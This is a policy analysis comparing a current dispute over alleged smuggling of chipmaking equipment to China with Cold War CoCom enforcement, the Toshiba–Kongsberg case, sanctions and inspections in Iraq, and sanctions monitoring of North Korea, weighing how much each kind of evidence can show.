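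This also answers ASML's complaint that it has to prove a negative. ASML can nearly prove that no complete machine is missing, because it has a list of every one. Nobody has a list of every part that would work in an EUV machine, let alone of everything that former engineers remember, so no inspection could show that no such parts or knowledge reached China.

Commercial interests make each side doubt the other's motives. ASML wants to protect its sales in China, while American toolmakers say looser Dutch and Japanese rules put them at a disadvantage. Lutnick raised the EUV concern in a meeting that also covered ASML's investment in the United States, and some European officials suspect that Washington wants to push ASML to move more of its business there. The Dutch complaint about American chip sales to China adds to this distrust, because only EUV machines can make the H200.

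We cannot tell from these interests whether the allegation is true. They count against the central claim, because ASML has more to lose than anyone if China copies its EUV machine. Its shares fell by up to 2.7% on the day of the allegation, but by about 10% in two days when news broke of a Chinese rival in DUV. A chipmaker disposing of an old machine, or a dealer in used parts, would have less reason than ASML to be careful.

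### Procedures that could narrow the dispute

Governments could first require each allegation to name the item, the approximate date and the rule allegedly broken. This would keep complaints about legal DUV sales out of arguments about smuggling. When a member of the Dutch parliament asked Sjoerdsma how the government distinguishes legal sales from smuggling in its talks with allies, he referred to his earlier answers, which do not explain it.

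ASML could also give both governments a confidential list of the serial number, location and condition of every EUV machine, updated each year. If a machine has been taken apart, ASML should track its light source, mirrors and other major modules separately, since a laboratory copying the machine would want those most. Chipmakers might object that the list reveals their production capacity, so only a few officials should see it.

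Dutch customs officers and American specialists could then inspect the machines together, starting with the 26 decommissioned ones. Inspecting machines in other countries would require those governments' consent. Putting Dutch officers in charge would address Sjoerdsma's insistence that the Dutch government decides on enforcement, while American specialists could check for themselves whether anyone had swapped a serial plate.

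Secret evidence is harder to share. Washington could give Dutch customs a part number, a port and a rough date without saying how it learned them. If customs then found the shipment in its own records, it would have evidence that a court could use. But a detail known to very few people can expose the source, so American officials will sometimes have good reason to refuse.

The two governments also act on different amounts of proof. Washington put Megaspeed on the Entity List because of a risk of diversion, before anyone had charged it with a crime. Sjoerdsma says that Dutch enforcement decisions rest on Dutch law, "objective facts" and an independent assessment of the risk. The governments could agree in advance on what each level of evidence should lead to, for example:

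| Evidence | Response |
|---|---|
| A credible tip that nobody has confirmed | A joint check of the inventory within 30 days, without publicity |
| A document or object that supports the tip | A formal customs investigation, with the results shared |
| Proof that would stand up in court | Prosecution by the country that has jurisdiction |
| A completed check that finds nothing | A joint statement that closes the claim unless new evidence appears |

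Under such an agreement, an "unverified" but "not unfounded" claim in April would have led to a check of the decommissioned machines by summer. The low threshold for a first check matters because an ally's initial denial can be wrong, as Japan's was in the 1980s about Toshiba's sales to the Soviet Union.

None of this would resolve the argument over DUV, because both governments already know what ASML sold. To settle it, they would have to agree on which chips China should be unable to make, then judge licences for machines, parts and servicing against that goal.

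## How CoCom held and leaked during the Cold War

The United States and its allies also argued over secret evidence and unequal rules during the Cold War. From 1950 to 1994 they coordinated their export controls through the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (CoCom), which met in Paris and tried to keep militarily useful goods from the Soviet bloc and China. Its members were Japan and nearly all the NATO countries. Many records from the period are now public, so researchers can check how reliable the officials' evidence of erosion was.

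### Lists without inspectors

CoCom kept separate lists for weapons, for nuclear materials, and for industrial goods with possible military uses, such as computers and machine tools. Members argued mostly about the industrial list. They agreed not to sell its most sensitive items without permission, to limit how much they sold of others, and to monitor how buyers used the rest, according to the Office of Technology Assessment's *Multilateral Export Control Policy* (1979), a study for Congress. A government that wanted to allow an embargoed sale had to ask CoCom for an exception, and any member could block the request.

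CoCom rested on a gentlemen's agreement, not a treaty, so it could not enforce its decisions. Each government issued its own licences and punished its own companies. CoCom had no legal basis for sending inspectors, and West German officials thought it would probably collapse if it became a formal organisation, because some members, notably France, would not acknowledge it in public. *The Toshiba-Kongsberg Incident* (Wrubel, 1989) puts CoCom's permanent staff at about a dozen people and its annual budget at roughly $500,000.

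Olav Wicken (1988, *Stille propell i storpolitisk storm*) found that customs officers in Norway, Japan and the United States were not equipped to inspect exports and relied on exporters' own paperwork.

At first, American aid held CoCom together. In 1949 the United States gave Western Europe $6.3 billion, more than three times the value of Western Europe's trade with Eastern Europe. By 1955 the trade was worth more than the aid. The Battle Act of 1951 allowed the United States to cut off aid to countries that shipped embargoed goods, but Washington never did so, and approving an exception in CoCom gave it a legal reason not to.

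### Counting items and exceptions

The simplest measure of erosion was the length of the embargo list, which shrank from 285 items in January 1952 to 149 in March 1976, mostly soon after the Korean War. The value of the exceptions that CoCom approved rose from $11 million in 1967 to $214 million in 1977, about a tenfold increase after inflation. The list's length alone would suggest that the controls were stable in roughly the same period, since it fell only from 161 items in 1965 to 149 in 1976.

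| Year | Requests | Approved | Refused | Refusals as a share of decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1974 | 1,380 | 1,243 | 12 | 1.0% |
| 1975 | 1,798 | 1,646 | 22 | 1.3% |
| 1976 | 1,057 | 884 | 36 | 3.9% |
| 1977 | 1,087 | 836 | 31 | 3.6% |

The rest of the requests were pending or withdrawn. Refusals were rare, but governments had little reason to submit requests they expected to fail, so the refusal rate doesn't measure how many sales the list prevented. The growth in exceptions is also ambiguous. Computers made up more than half of the exceptions' value in 1977, and they improved every year while the list's limits stayed the same between reviews. As a result, more and more ordinary machines would have needed an exception even if CoCom had not become more lenient.

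The figures are better evidence of why allies resented the United States. It made about two fifths of the requests in 1977, and CoCom refused none of them. CoCom turned down 31 requests, all from other countries, and the United States had objected to 30 of them.

Sales that governments never brought to CoCom do not appear in the table. In 1976 an American company, Cyril Bath, applied to sell ten metal-forming presses to the Soviet Union. Washington first refused, then changed its mind because French companies were already selling similar presses, and sent the case to CoCom. Investigators found that the French had never asked for CoCom's approval. CoCom then refused the American request because France had not admitted to the sales. The exceptions file would have shown the American request but not the French sales.

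After the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in December 1979, the United States persuaded its partners to stop granting exceptions to CoCom's controls, according to the National Academies, which advise the American government on science. Kongsberg, a Norwegian arms maker, signed the contract for the most notorious sale that broke CoCom's rules in April 1981, when the number of exceptions would have looked lower than it had in years.

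### Moscow's own accounts

In 1981 and 1982, Vladimir Vetrov, a KGB officer code-named Farewell, gave French intelligence thousands of documents about how Moscow collected Western technology. The US Department of Defense's *Soviet Acquisition of Militarily Significant Western Technology* (1985) contains similar material, although the Pentagon said only that the United States and its allies had obtained the information directly.

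The Soviet Military Industrial Commission (VPK) listed the Western equipment and documents that weapons designers wanted. It assigned the requests to the KGB, military intelligence and other agencies, then recorded what arrived and how much money it saved. Between 1976 and 1980 the agencies filled more than 3,500 requests. Soviet ministries reported saving 1.4 billion rubles in research costs, and by the early 1980s more than 5,000 military projects a year were benefiting from the acquired material. Documents on the American F-18 fighter, for example, reportedly saved Soviet radar designers about five years.

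These records are much better evidence than a count of seizures, because Soviet officials kept them for their own use. But the Pentagon noted that Soviet managers tended to inflate savings, though it thought the total savings figure was conservative because it left out capital costs. The total also doesn't subtract the cost of the technology. The VPK set aside about half a billion rubles a year for purchases, or 2.5 billion over five years. If it spent only a third of that, in line with the share of requests it satisfied each year, the net saving was about 570 million rubles, or 40% of the published figure.

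The 5,000 projects are even harder to interpret. Most gained a higher technical standard or a shorter research phase, and only about 100 a year changed their technical approach as a result. Intelligence services also collected about 90% of the most valuable material, much of it by spying, which export licensing could not have prevented. The VPK's savings could therefore have risen because spying improved, even if CoCom worked as well as before.

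The Pentagon took the unmet requests, about two thirds of the total each year, as a strong sign that Western countermeasures had some effect. That is plausible, but the lists were growing by about 15% a year, and longer lists could lower the success rate even if the collectors were getting better.

Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger drew a much simpler conclusion from the study, telling reporters that "we are subsidizing the military buildup of the Soviet Union" (Los Angeles Times, *Allies Subsidize Soviet Buildup*, 1985). The CIA had been more careful in a secret report, describing the damage to Western security as "difficult-to-measure, but identifiable". That description fits the Soviet records, which are reliable evidence of what Moscow wanted and who collected it, but much weaker evidence of how far it changed the military balance.

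### The Toshiba–Kongsberg sale

In autumn 1979, Soviet trade officials asked a small Japanese trading company, Wako Koeki, to find them computer-controlled milling machines. Toshiba Machine, a subsidiary of the electronics group Toshiba, agreed to supply four for about $17 million. Each was two storeys high, weighed 100 to 120 tonnes and could move along nine axes at once to cut ship propellers up to 11 metres across. Norway's state-owned Kongsberg Våpenfabrikk supplied the control systems for about $2 million.

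CoCom allowed exports only of machines that controlled no more than two axes at once, so the companies declared the machines as two-axis equipment, and Toshiba Machine said they were for an electric utility in Leningrad. The companies' engineers installed them at the city's Baltic shipyard in 1983 and 1984. Toshiba Machine also sold the Soviet Union four smaller five-axis machines, for a total of eight.

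The machines Toshiba Machine sold were enormous, but they left Japan openly with false papers, so nobody had to hide them. This weakens ASML's argument that its 180-tonne EUV machines are too big to move unnoticed. ASML's case is still stronger in one respect, because a smuggler would have to deceive ASML, whereas Toshiba Machine took part in the deception.

Accounts differ on how the sale came to light. Wako Koeki's representative in Moscow lost his job, allegedly demanded money for his silence, and wrote to CoCom in December 1985 when nobody paid. Pentagon officials, however, said they had pieced the story together from a series of clues. Licensing officers and customs checks get no credit in either account.

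*The Toshiba Case* (1990), by a CIA analyst whose name the agency has withheld, gives a chronology of what followed. The United States raised the matter with Japan in 1986, and Japan denied it. Japan rejected the allegation again that December, relying on information from Toshiba, and again early in 1987, while Norway was starting a serious investigation. Japan began to investigate only after American newspapers reported the story in April, and it admitted the violation that summer.

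One exposed sale led Norwegian police to discover that Kongsberg had illegally exported more than 100 control systems to the Soviet Union between 1974 and 1987. The Los Angeles Times' *Illegal Sales to Soviets Probed by Norway* reported that many had gone with milling machines from French, British, Italian and West German companies. Wicken concludes that most of these systems controlled three axes and hardly improved Soviet production. Only three orders were serious, so treating all the exports as equally harmful would exaggerate the damage.

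### Did the machines make submarines quieter?

The machines mattered to Washington because they could cut quieter propellers, and navies find submarines mainly by listening for them. American politicians said the sale had reduced the noise of Soviet submarines to a twentieth of its former level. Pentagon officials estimated that the Soviet Union had gained seven to ten years in propeller development and that the United States would have to spend $25 billion to $30 billion to catch up. Proving these claims would take much more evidence than proving the violation.

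| Claim | Evidence | How firm |
|---|---|---|
| The companies broke the rules | Contracts, false papers, admissions by both governments | Proved |
| Soviet yards used the machines for submarine propellers | Installation at a naval shipyard | Likely, but American officials changed their minds about which machines |
| The yards could make quiet propellers faster | Norwegian and American experts' judgement | Plausible, but of unknown size |
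| The machines cut noise to a twentieth | Politicians' statements | Not shown |
| The damage came to $30 billion | Pentagon estimates | Depends on the claims above it |

To prove that the machines made Soviet submarines quieter, officials would have had to show how noisy the submarines would have been without them. Norway's defence research institute thought that the submarines' noise had been halving every three years since the late 1960s. At that rate, noise would have fallen by a factor of about 2.5 in the four years after the first deliveries, even without the machines. So even if noise did fall twentyfold in those four years, the machines could account for at most an eightfold reduction, and only if nothing else had sped up the trend.

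Other things had probably made Soviet submarines quieter. Soviet designers were also improving hulls and engines, and the machinery inside a nuclear submarine probably made more noise than the propeller. The American navy secretary put much of the blame on John Walker, a navy officer who had spied for Moscow for 17 years and revealed how the United States tracked submarines. A senior American admiral described the Soviet gains as "more evolutionary than revolutionary".

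Timing is weak evidence that Toshiba's machines made Soviet submarines quieter, because quieter engines entered service in the same years. When Toshiba said that its engineers had seen similar French machines in the Soviet Union in 1983, an American official replied that submarines "started to get silent only after the Toshiba stuff went in" (Los Angeles Times, *Toshiba*). But the Oscar class, which Norway's defence chief listed among the quieter new submarines, dates from 1981, two years before the first Toshiba machine arrived.

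The best-supported view is that Soviet workers could already finish quiet propellers by hand, but slowly, and that the machines helped them equip a fleet of about 300 submarines sooner. That was a real military gain, but nobody has published a reliable estimate of its size.

Similarly, the serial number on the Blackwell rack in Shanghai is strong evidence of a violation, but it can't show how much any Chinese model improved.

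Officials also had reasons to prefer the larger claims, which helps to explain why the least certain ones got the most attention. According to the CIA analyst, many in the Defense Department "used and leaked" the agency's findings to argue for more submarine funding. Wicken thinks the Pentagon office responsible for technology security publicised the affair because Congress was about to loosen export controls.

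### Sanctions and reforms

The Senate voted to ban Toshiba's products from the United States for two to five years, and the company hired lobbyists to fight the ban. Toshiba's chairman and president resigned, although outside lawyers cleared the parent company of knowing about the sales. The lawyers concluded that Toshiba Machine's most senior managers had authorised the sales, The Christian Science Monitor reported.

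Japan barred Toshiba Machine from trading with the Soviet bloc for a year, lengthened the maximum prison term for violations from three years to five, and planned to increase its inspectors from 34 to 80. Norway closed Kongsberg's trading company, charged its manager, and proposed extending the time limit for prosecutions from two years to ten. At the time, only six Norwegian officials handled export licences.

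The time limit mattered in Japan too. A Tokyo court convicted Toshiba Machine and two executives of supplying parts and software, but prosecutors could not charge them with selling the machines because the three-year limit had expired (Los Angeles Times, *Toshiba Unit, 2 Executives Guilty in Export Case*). The convictions therefore make the affair look less serious than it was.

In August 1987 the CIA told the White House that it had new, "strong" but not conclusive evidence that Toshiba itself had sold chipmaking technology to Eastern Europe. The Japanese government denied it. A Pentagon official complained that the CIA should brief only what it could prove in court, while another senior official said the United States had sent troops abroad on less evidence. Congress passed a trade law with sanctions against the companies in August 1988. A CIA analyst expected more arguments like this over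 proof.

### Counting the cost

In 1987, during the Toshiba scandal, a National Academies panel published *Balancing the National Interest*, a study of what the controls cost and achieved. It estimated that they had cost the American economy about $9.3 billion and 188,000 jobs in 1985. Most of the cost came from sales lost in friendly countries, where buyers could avoid American re-export rules by choosing another supplier. The panel still supported controls but wanted shorter control lists that all the allies enforced the same way.

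There was no comparable figure for the benefits. Wrubel notes that the Defense Department could not work out what illegal diversion cost the West overall. If its $30 billion estimate for the Toshiba sale was right, preventing one such sale would have paid for more than three years of controls. If the true damage was a tenth of that, preventing it would have paid for about four months. The estimate of what the controls cost is uncertain too, because it depends on what companies would have sold without them. Estimates of how much the chip controls deny China have the same weakness.

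### Quarrels that did not end CoCom

In December 1981 Poland's government imposed martial law. President Reagan responded by barring American companies from supplying equipment for a pipeline that would carry Siberian gas to Western Europe. In June 1982 he extended the ban to their foreign subsidiaries and to foreign companies that made equipment under American licences. Britain, France, Italy and West Germany refused to comply and backed the companies that wanted to honour their contracts. Reagan dropped the ban in November.

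The pipeline ban was an American sanction, not a CoCom control, but it drew the same objection that the Dutch now make to the MATCH Act. The open defiance of the ban would have been a misleading sign of CoCom's health, because in the same year CoCom held its first high-level meeting since its founding, and the National Academies panel later described the organisation as rejuvenated.

An earlier dispute better shows the effects of a divided embargo. In 1962 Washington tried to stop its allies from selling the Soviet Union large steel pipe for an oil pipeline to Eastern Europe. It went through NATO because it knew Britain would refuse in CoCom. West Germany made its companies cancel their contracts, but Britain, Italy and Japan kept selling. The pipeline opened only about a year late, and the Soviet Union expanded its own pipe production.

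### The end of CoCom and the Wassenaar Arrangement

CoCom lost its main purpose when the Soviet bloc collapsed. The United States proposed changes to the controls on 1 May 1990, members agreed on a much shorter "core list" in 1991, and CoCom closed on 31 March 1994. The controls eroded in the sense that their target could buy far more than before, but members loosened them deliberately, and neither smuggling nor allied defiance forced them to.

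The Wassenaar Arrangement, which began work in 1996, is much weaker than CoCom, where a single member could block another's sale to the Soviet Union. Wassenaar's members, which include Russia, tell each other about some of their sales and refusals, but each government decides its own licences and cannot veto anyone else's.

### How far the comparison with chips holds

CoCom and today's chip controls closely resemble each other in some ways. In both periods, exporters got past officials by describing goods falsely, as two-axis milling machines during the Cold War and as "storage chassis" in the recent case of goods sent to Shanghai. Allies suspected both times that American security rules protected American companies. China was also a target both times, although its treatment changed with politics. During the Korean War, CoCom's rules were stricter for China than for the Soviet Union. The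 two sets of rules became equal in 1957, and in 1983 the United States relaxed its own licensing of computers and electronics manufacturing equipment for China.

The biggest difference between the CoCom era and today is trade. In the early 1980s, trade with the Soviet bloc accounted for about 1.7% of American exports and 2% to 6% of the larger European countries' total trade, so most Western governments could afford to restrict it. The Jamestown Foundation (2023) argues that China's deep integration into the world economy makes controlling exports far more complex, and that the United States should lead in creating a new CoCom with effective enforcement. The same integration would make a new CoCom hard to create.

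But national averages can hide how much particular companies depend on a market. Kongsberg sold about 30% of its control systems to the Soviet bloc, and its computer division was close to bankruptcy when it broke the rules. ASML earned a similar share of its sales in China in 2025, which helps to explain why the Dutch government resists new restrictions. ASML is highly profitable, however, so the similarity is not a reason to think it would cheat.

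Washington's leverage over its allies once came from aid, which they needed less as they grew richer. It now comes from the American technology in foreign products. Washington can use this leverage without an ally's consent, but foreign companies can try to design their products without that technology.

Technology also changes much faster now. CoCom reviewed its lists every three or four years, while Washington has rewritten the chip rules almost every year. A milling machine can cut propellers for decades, so eight machines could matter for a long time. A smuggled H100 loses much of its value within a few years, so smugglers have to keep bringing in newer chips to have the same effect. Lithography machines, like milling machines, stay useful for longer.

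Slow detection does more harm with chips than it did with machine tools. About four years passed between the arrival of the first Toshiba machines and Japan's admission. A similar delay today would cover most of a chip's useful life.

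## Iraq and North Korea after the inspectors left

CoCom had no inspectors, but the United Nations had weapons inspectors in Iraq until December 1998 and, until April 2024, a panel that tracked how North Korea evaded sanctions. After each left, governments had to judge from outside whether the controls were still working. Investigators later searched Iraq, so we can compare the judgements made about it with what they found.

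### What inspectors in Iraq could account for

The UN Security Council imposed sanctions on Iraq in August 1990, after it invaded Kuwait. After Iraq lost the war that followed, the Council ordered it to give up its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons and any missile with a range above 150 km, and made lifting the sanctions conditional on disarmament. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) handled the nuclear programme, and a new body, the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM), handled the rest.

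Lopez and Cortright (2004), who argue that the sanctions worked, report that inspectors disposed of 480,000 litres of chemical agent, accounted for all but two of Iraq's 819 Scud missiles, and demolished its main biological weapons plant. From 1994 the inspectors also had cameras and chemical sensors at Iraqi sites and could visit without notice. UNSCOM uncovered secret deals between Iraq and more than 500 companies in 40 countries, and the whole effort cost about $30 million a year, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2011).

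Iraq made its weapons much harder to account for by secretly destroying many of them in 1991 with no UN witnesses. It also ordered officials to erase all evidence of the biological programme. After Saddam Hussein's son-in-law, who had run the weapons programmes, defected in 1995, Iraq had to admit that it had hidden missiles and parts, which it said it had since destroyed. The inspectors could not verify this and became warier of everything else Iraq told them.

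UNSCOM was left with inventory gaps like those Nvidia later found at Megaspeed. According to a table published by the Parliament of Australia, Iraq declared 1,243 aerial bombs of one type filled with mustard gas, and UNSCOM counted 1,233. For unfilled bombs of the same type, Iraq declared 8,122 and UNSCOM counted 7,627, a gap of 6%. Fifty missile warheads were also unaccounted for.

### How missing records became hidden weapons

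In the summer of 1998 UNSCOM reported evidence that Iraq had loaded the nerve agent VX into missile warheads, which Iraq had denied. Iraq's government apparently concluded that it would never satisfy the inspectors, and it ended full cooperation in August. The inspectors left that December, just before the United States and Britain bombed Iraq, and none returned until November 2002.

Iraq's accounts still had gaps after the inspections ended. In January 2003 Hans Blix, who led UNSCOM's successor, UNMOVIC, told the Security Council that Iraq's records did not account for 6,500 chemical bombs and about 1,000 tonnes of agent. That March, UNMOVIC's *Unresolved Disarmament Issues* (2003) set out all the open questions in 173 pages. Bad record-keeping, secret destruction and hidden stocks could each have produced such gaps, but many officials in Washington assumed that Iraq had hidden stocks.

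Lopez and Cortright argue that the inspectors' departure encouraged this reading, because American officials then had to rely on defectors and fell back on worst-case assumptions. Charles Duelfer, a former UNSCOM deputy who later led the search for the weapons, similarly told PBS (2004) that the United States had few sources inside Iraq and lacked "ground truth".

Saddam made matters worse by deliberately leaving it unclear whether Iraq had banned weapons, in order to deter Iran. Many of his own senior officials did not know whether it did, so an Iraqi general could have told a foreign spy in good faith that the weapons existed.

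The inspectors who returned in November 2002 carried out about 700 inspections in four months and found no banned stockpiles. They found that a new missile, the Al Samoud II, exceeded the permitted range by 30 km, and Iraq had begun destroying the missiles when the United States and its allies invaded in March 2003. Questions about the old stocks remained unanswered because Iraq had burned the relevant records or never kept them.

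### What investigators found in 2004

After the invasion, the Iraq Survey Group, an American, British and Australian team, searched Iraq, interviewed captured officials and collected millions of pages of documents. Its final report (2004), usually called the Duelfer report, concluded that the weapons programmes had largely ended years earlier.

| Programme | Main finding | What Iraq could still have done |
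|---|---|---|
| Nuclear | Ended in 1991, with no concerted effort to restart it | Little, because its expertise had decayed |
| Chemical | Iraq destroyed its undeclared stocks in 1991, and there was no credible sign of new production | Make large amounts of mustard gas within three to six months |
| Biological | Iraq destroyed its weapons in 1991 and 1992 and abandoned the programme in the mid-1990s | Restart an elementary programme within weeks or months |
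| Long-range missiles | No sign that Iraq kept any Scuds after 1991 | Develop designs with ranges of 400 to 1,000 km, none of which reached production |

A large gap in a weapons inventory can matter little, as it did with Iraq's biological bombs. Iraq had declared 157, and the investigators judged that it had secretly destroyed at least 132. The other 25 were 16% of the total, but any that survived would probably have contained only degraded agent.

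The inspectors' departure did help Iraq's missile program. The UN had let Iraq keep short-range missiles, so its missile engineers and factories had kept working. After 1998 Iraq bought more parts abroad, including at least 380 rocket engines, and designed missiles that would have exceeded the UN's range limit. Outsiders had overestimated Iraq's old weapons stocks, but they were right to worry that Iraq would take advantage of the inspectors' absence.

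Duelfer's findings are also limited because looters had stripped many of the sites and the detainees feared prosecution. He suggested that "we recognized no evidence" might be more accurate than saying there was none. He also could not rule out that Iraq had moved some material abroad before the war, although he expressed confidence in the overall picture in a later addendum.

### Signs that the sanctions were eroding

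The evidence that sanctions on Iraq were eroding was mostly financial. Under the Oil-for-Food programme, which began in 1996, Iraq could sell oil if the proceeds went into a UN account that paid for approved goods. GAO's *Lessons Learned from Oil for Food Program* (2006) reports that the programme brought in more than $67 billion and delivered $31 billion in humanitarian aid. Iraq demanded secret surcharges from oil buyers and 10% kickbacks from suppliers, and sold oil to its neighbours outside the programme. The Duelfer report estimates that Iraq's disposable income grew from about $250 million in 1996 to $2.76 billion in 2001.

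Estimates of Iraq's total illicit income are fairly close. The Iraq Survey Group put it at $10.9 billion between 1990 and 2003, including $1.7 billion from abuse of the Oil-for-Food programme. An independent inquiry led by Paul Volcker, quoted on ReliefWeb, estimated $1.8 billion from abuse of the programme and $10.99 billion from oil smuggled outside it. The GAO estimated $10.1 billion for 1997 to 2002 alone, according to Lopez and Cortright.

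By the Duelfer figures, about 84% of Iraq's illicit money came from sales outside the Oil-for-Food programme, although the scandal over the programme drew most of the attention. Most of those sales were made under trade agreements with neighbouring governments. Jordan accounted for $4.4 billion, Syria $2.8 billion and Turkey $710 million.

The largest leak in the sanctions was Iraq's open trade with Jordan, which an analyst looking only for smugglers would have missed. The UN sanctions committee "took note" of the trade in 1991 but neither approved nor condemned it, because Jordan depended on Iraqi oil. The Congressional Research Service's *Iraq* (2007) says that investigators questioned why committee members, including the United States, did nothing for ten years to stop Iraq's oil sales outside the programme.

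The Syrian trade was better hidden but might have shown up in public figures. Syria burned cheap Iraqi oil at home and exported more of its own. Anyone who compared Syria's exports with its production and consumption could have noticed that it was exporting more oil than it should have had left after domestic use.

Iraq's growing income did not mean it was building up banned weapons. The budget of its military industry commission grew from $7.8 million in 1996 to $500 million in 2003, yet the investigators found no restarted nuclear, chemical or biological programme. Income measures what Iraq could afford, and even that was modest by its earlier standards. Lopez and Cortright cite State Department estimates that Iraqi military spending fell from over $15 billion in 1989 to under $1.4 billion a year in the 1990s.

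The United States feared that support for the sanctions on Iraq was about to collapse, and in early 2001 it proposed "smart sanctions". These would allow most civilian goods, keep the arms embargo, and set up a new system to screen goods with possible military uses. In practice, the reform switched the presumption from denial to approval, a bigger step than BIS took when it moved the H200 to case-by-case review. Russia wanted looser terms in 2001, but the Security Council adopted the reform in May 2002.

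Whether this was erosion depends on how erosion is measured. The reform let Iraq legally import much more, but it also removed the strongest argument against sanctions, the suffering of ordinary Iraqis. Lopez and Cortright think the reform could have kept the arms embargo going indefinitely.

### Had the sanctions worked, or were they about to fail?

Lopez and Cortright argue that sanctions disarmed Iraq by forcing it to accept inspectors and by denying it money and parts. Their argument holds only if Saddam wanted to rebuild his weapons and was stopped more by sanctions than by the 1991 war. The Duelfer report supports the claim that he wanted to rebuild them, though its investigators found no written plan and relied on interviews with Saddam and his officials. Rolf Ekeus, who led UNSCOM until 1997, supported the claim about sanctions, saying that they "sustained my operation almost for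 the whole time".

The claim about blocked parts has weaker support. Lopez and Cortright cite the interception of 115 missile gyroscopes in Jordan in 1995 and of the aluminium tubes that American officials later thought were for enriching uranium. Duelfer wrote that by about 2001 prohibited goods were entering Iraq "with virtually no problem", and that the tubes were the only notable exception.

Both accounts can be right if Iraq's restraint came to depend less on what it could buy and more on its hope of getting sanctions lifted. *Regime Strategic Intent*, the Duelfer report's chapter on Saddam's aims, concludes that starting any banned programme would have risked his progress towards ending sanctions. A leaky embargo could therefore still keep Iraq disarmed, as long as Saddam thought getting caught would prolong it.

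The opposing argument is that containment could not have lasted. In January 2004, Pollack (2004), in *Spies, Lies, and Weapons*, tried to explain why he and other supporters of the war had expected to find weapons. He conceded that Saddam would have rebuilt his weapons later than he had once believed, but still thought that containment "would not have lasted much longer" (quoted in History News Network's *Kenneth Pollack Takes Another Look*). Duelfer also doubted that anyone could have kept up the pressure of early 2003, because of the burden on the United States and on Iraqis, according to Lawrence Journal-World's *U.S. was 'almost all wrong' on Iraq threat, report says*.

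This argument holds only if sanctions would soon have ended, Saddam would then have rebuilt his weapons, and UN monitoring would also have ended or failed. The third condition gets the least attention. The Lawrence Journal-World's *U.N. officials say report ignored plans to monitor Iraqi weapons* reports that UN officials complained that Duelfer's key findings ignored it. Under the Council's resolutions, monitoring was to continue for years after sanctions ended, and the embargo would end only for civilian goods. "You couldn't have disarmament and stop monitoring afterward," said Demetrius Perricos, the chief UN inspector.

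Iraq kept inspectors out for almost four years. When the Security Council offered new terms in December 1999, Iraq ignored them and faced no further penalty. It let the inspectors back in only when an American army was gathering on its borders, and Duelfer thought Washington could not have kept that army there for long.

There is strong evidence that Iraq had no significant stocks of banned weapons in 2003. Some also claimed that containment was about to fail, but the invasion made that forecast impossible to test. Illicit income and Syrian cooperation made it quite plausible in 2001, but smart sanctions and the return of inspectors made it less so by the end of 2002. Even a correct forecast would not have been evidence that Iraq already had the weapons.

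### How the UN lost its panel on North Korea

The Security Council has imposed sanctions on North Korea since its first nuclear test in 2006. IAEA inspectors have been out of the country since 2009, so the UN has relied on evidence from outside. Its main source was the Panel of Experts, which included specialists from the United States, South Korea, China and Russia. The panel asked governments and companies for information and reported twice a year on how well countries were applying the sanctions.

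On 28 March 2024 Russia vetoed the renewal of the panel's mandate, which ran out on 30 April. Russia said the panel was no longer doing its job, the sanctions had failed and hurt ordinary North Koreans, and the Council should review them every year. Other members accused Russia of protecting its own purchases of North Korean arms, according to *DPRK (North Korea): Open Briefing* (2026) by Security Council Report, an independent organisation that follows the Council's work. The sanctions remain in force.

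That October, 11 governments set up the Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team (MSMT) to fill the gap.

| | Panel of Experts | Monitoring Team |
|---|---|---|
| Members | Experts from several countries, including China and Russia | Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, New Zealand, South Korea, the UK and the US |
| Legal standing | A Security Council mandate | A voluntary agreement outside the UN |
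| Access to evidence | Requests to governments and companies on the UN's behalf | Members' own information, open sources, and replies from countries it contacts |
| Output | Two general reports a year | Three reports by late 2026, on military ties with Russia, cybercrime and workers abroad |
| Main weakness | Russia and China could block findings about their own companies | Other governments may dismiss it as a Western project |

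Some Security Council members do not think the new team has the same authority as the panel, according to Security Council Report's *DPRK (North Korea)* (2026). WorldECR's *New North Korea sanctions monitoring team faces 'legitimacy' challenges* (2025) reports a warning from the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, that countries might disregard the team's findings and that enforcement would be difficult without the UN. The Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office's *Joint Statement of the Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team* (September 2026) shows that the 11 governments still want the old panel back.

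### Lost evidence and its substitutes

The panel's most valuable feature was its internal disagreement, because a finding signed by Russian and Chinese experts was hard to dismiss as Western propaganda. 38 North's *The New Face of North Korean Sanctions Monitoring* calls this a "challenge function" and questions whether the new team will be as rigorous without it. It also warns that the 11 governments might go easy on China or Russia to protect trade or diplomacy.

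The Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team reports in *The DPRK's Use of Overseas Labour to Violate and Evade UN Sanctions* (2026) that Russia disguises North Korean workers as students and employs some of them in drone factories. The UN Security Council had told all countries to send North Korean workers home by 2019.

The team's numbers are much less firm than its descriptions. It estimates that 35,600 to 101,280 North Koreans work abroad, including 20,000 to 70,000 in China and 15,000 to 30,000 in Russia. Most of the uncertainty comes from China. A figure as exact as 101,280 implies more precision than the estimate has.

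The income estimate, $450 million to $800 million in 2025, is hard to reconcile with the number of workers. Dividing the low ends of the two ranges gives about $12,600 per worker, and dividing the high ends gives about $7,900. Yet the team puts average wages in Russia at $7,500 a year and says they can be up to five times those in China. Computer specialists, who may earn up to $10,000 a month, could explain part of the difference, but ranges from different sources need not be consistent.

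Before publishing, the team warned 35 countries that it would report on North Korean workers there, and its report included replies that contained new information. 38 North had predicted that neutral governments would mostly ignore the team and that multinational companies would pay more attention because they fear losing access to Western banks. Any useful replies from governments would count against that prediction, although replying is much easier than expelling workers.

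Open sources have replaced some of the panel's work on activity too large to hide. The Open Source Centre, a British non-profit, found that Russian ships had carried 8 to 11 million rounds of ammunition from North Korea since mid-2023. A state-funded South Korean institute counted 21,000 North Korean personnel sent to Russia by December 2025. Chinese trade with North Korea returned to its pre-pandemic level in 2025, according to media reports cited by Security Council Report.

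Public records are less useful for tracing stolen cryptocurrency, front companies and small electronic parts. The new team's evidence on these comes partly from its members' intelligence services, so outsiders cannot check it, and the team, unlike its predecessor, has no Russian or Chinese members to check it either.

### The weapons programme since the panel closed

In April 2026 the IAEA's director general, Rafael Grossi, said that North Korea had made "very serious" advances, probably including a new uranium enrichment plant, and estimated its arsenal at "a few dozen" warheads. In June North Korea unveiled a new plant for nuclear material, and in July its leaders adopted measures to expand its nuclear forces.

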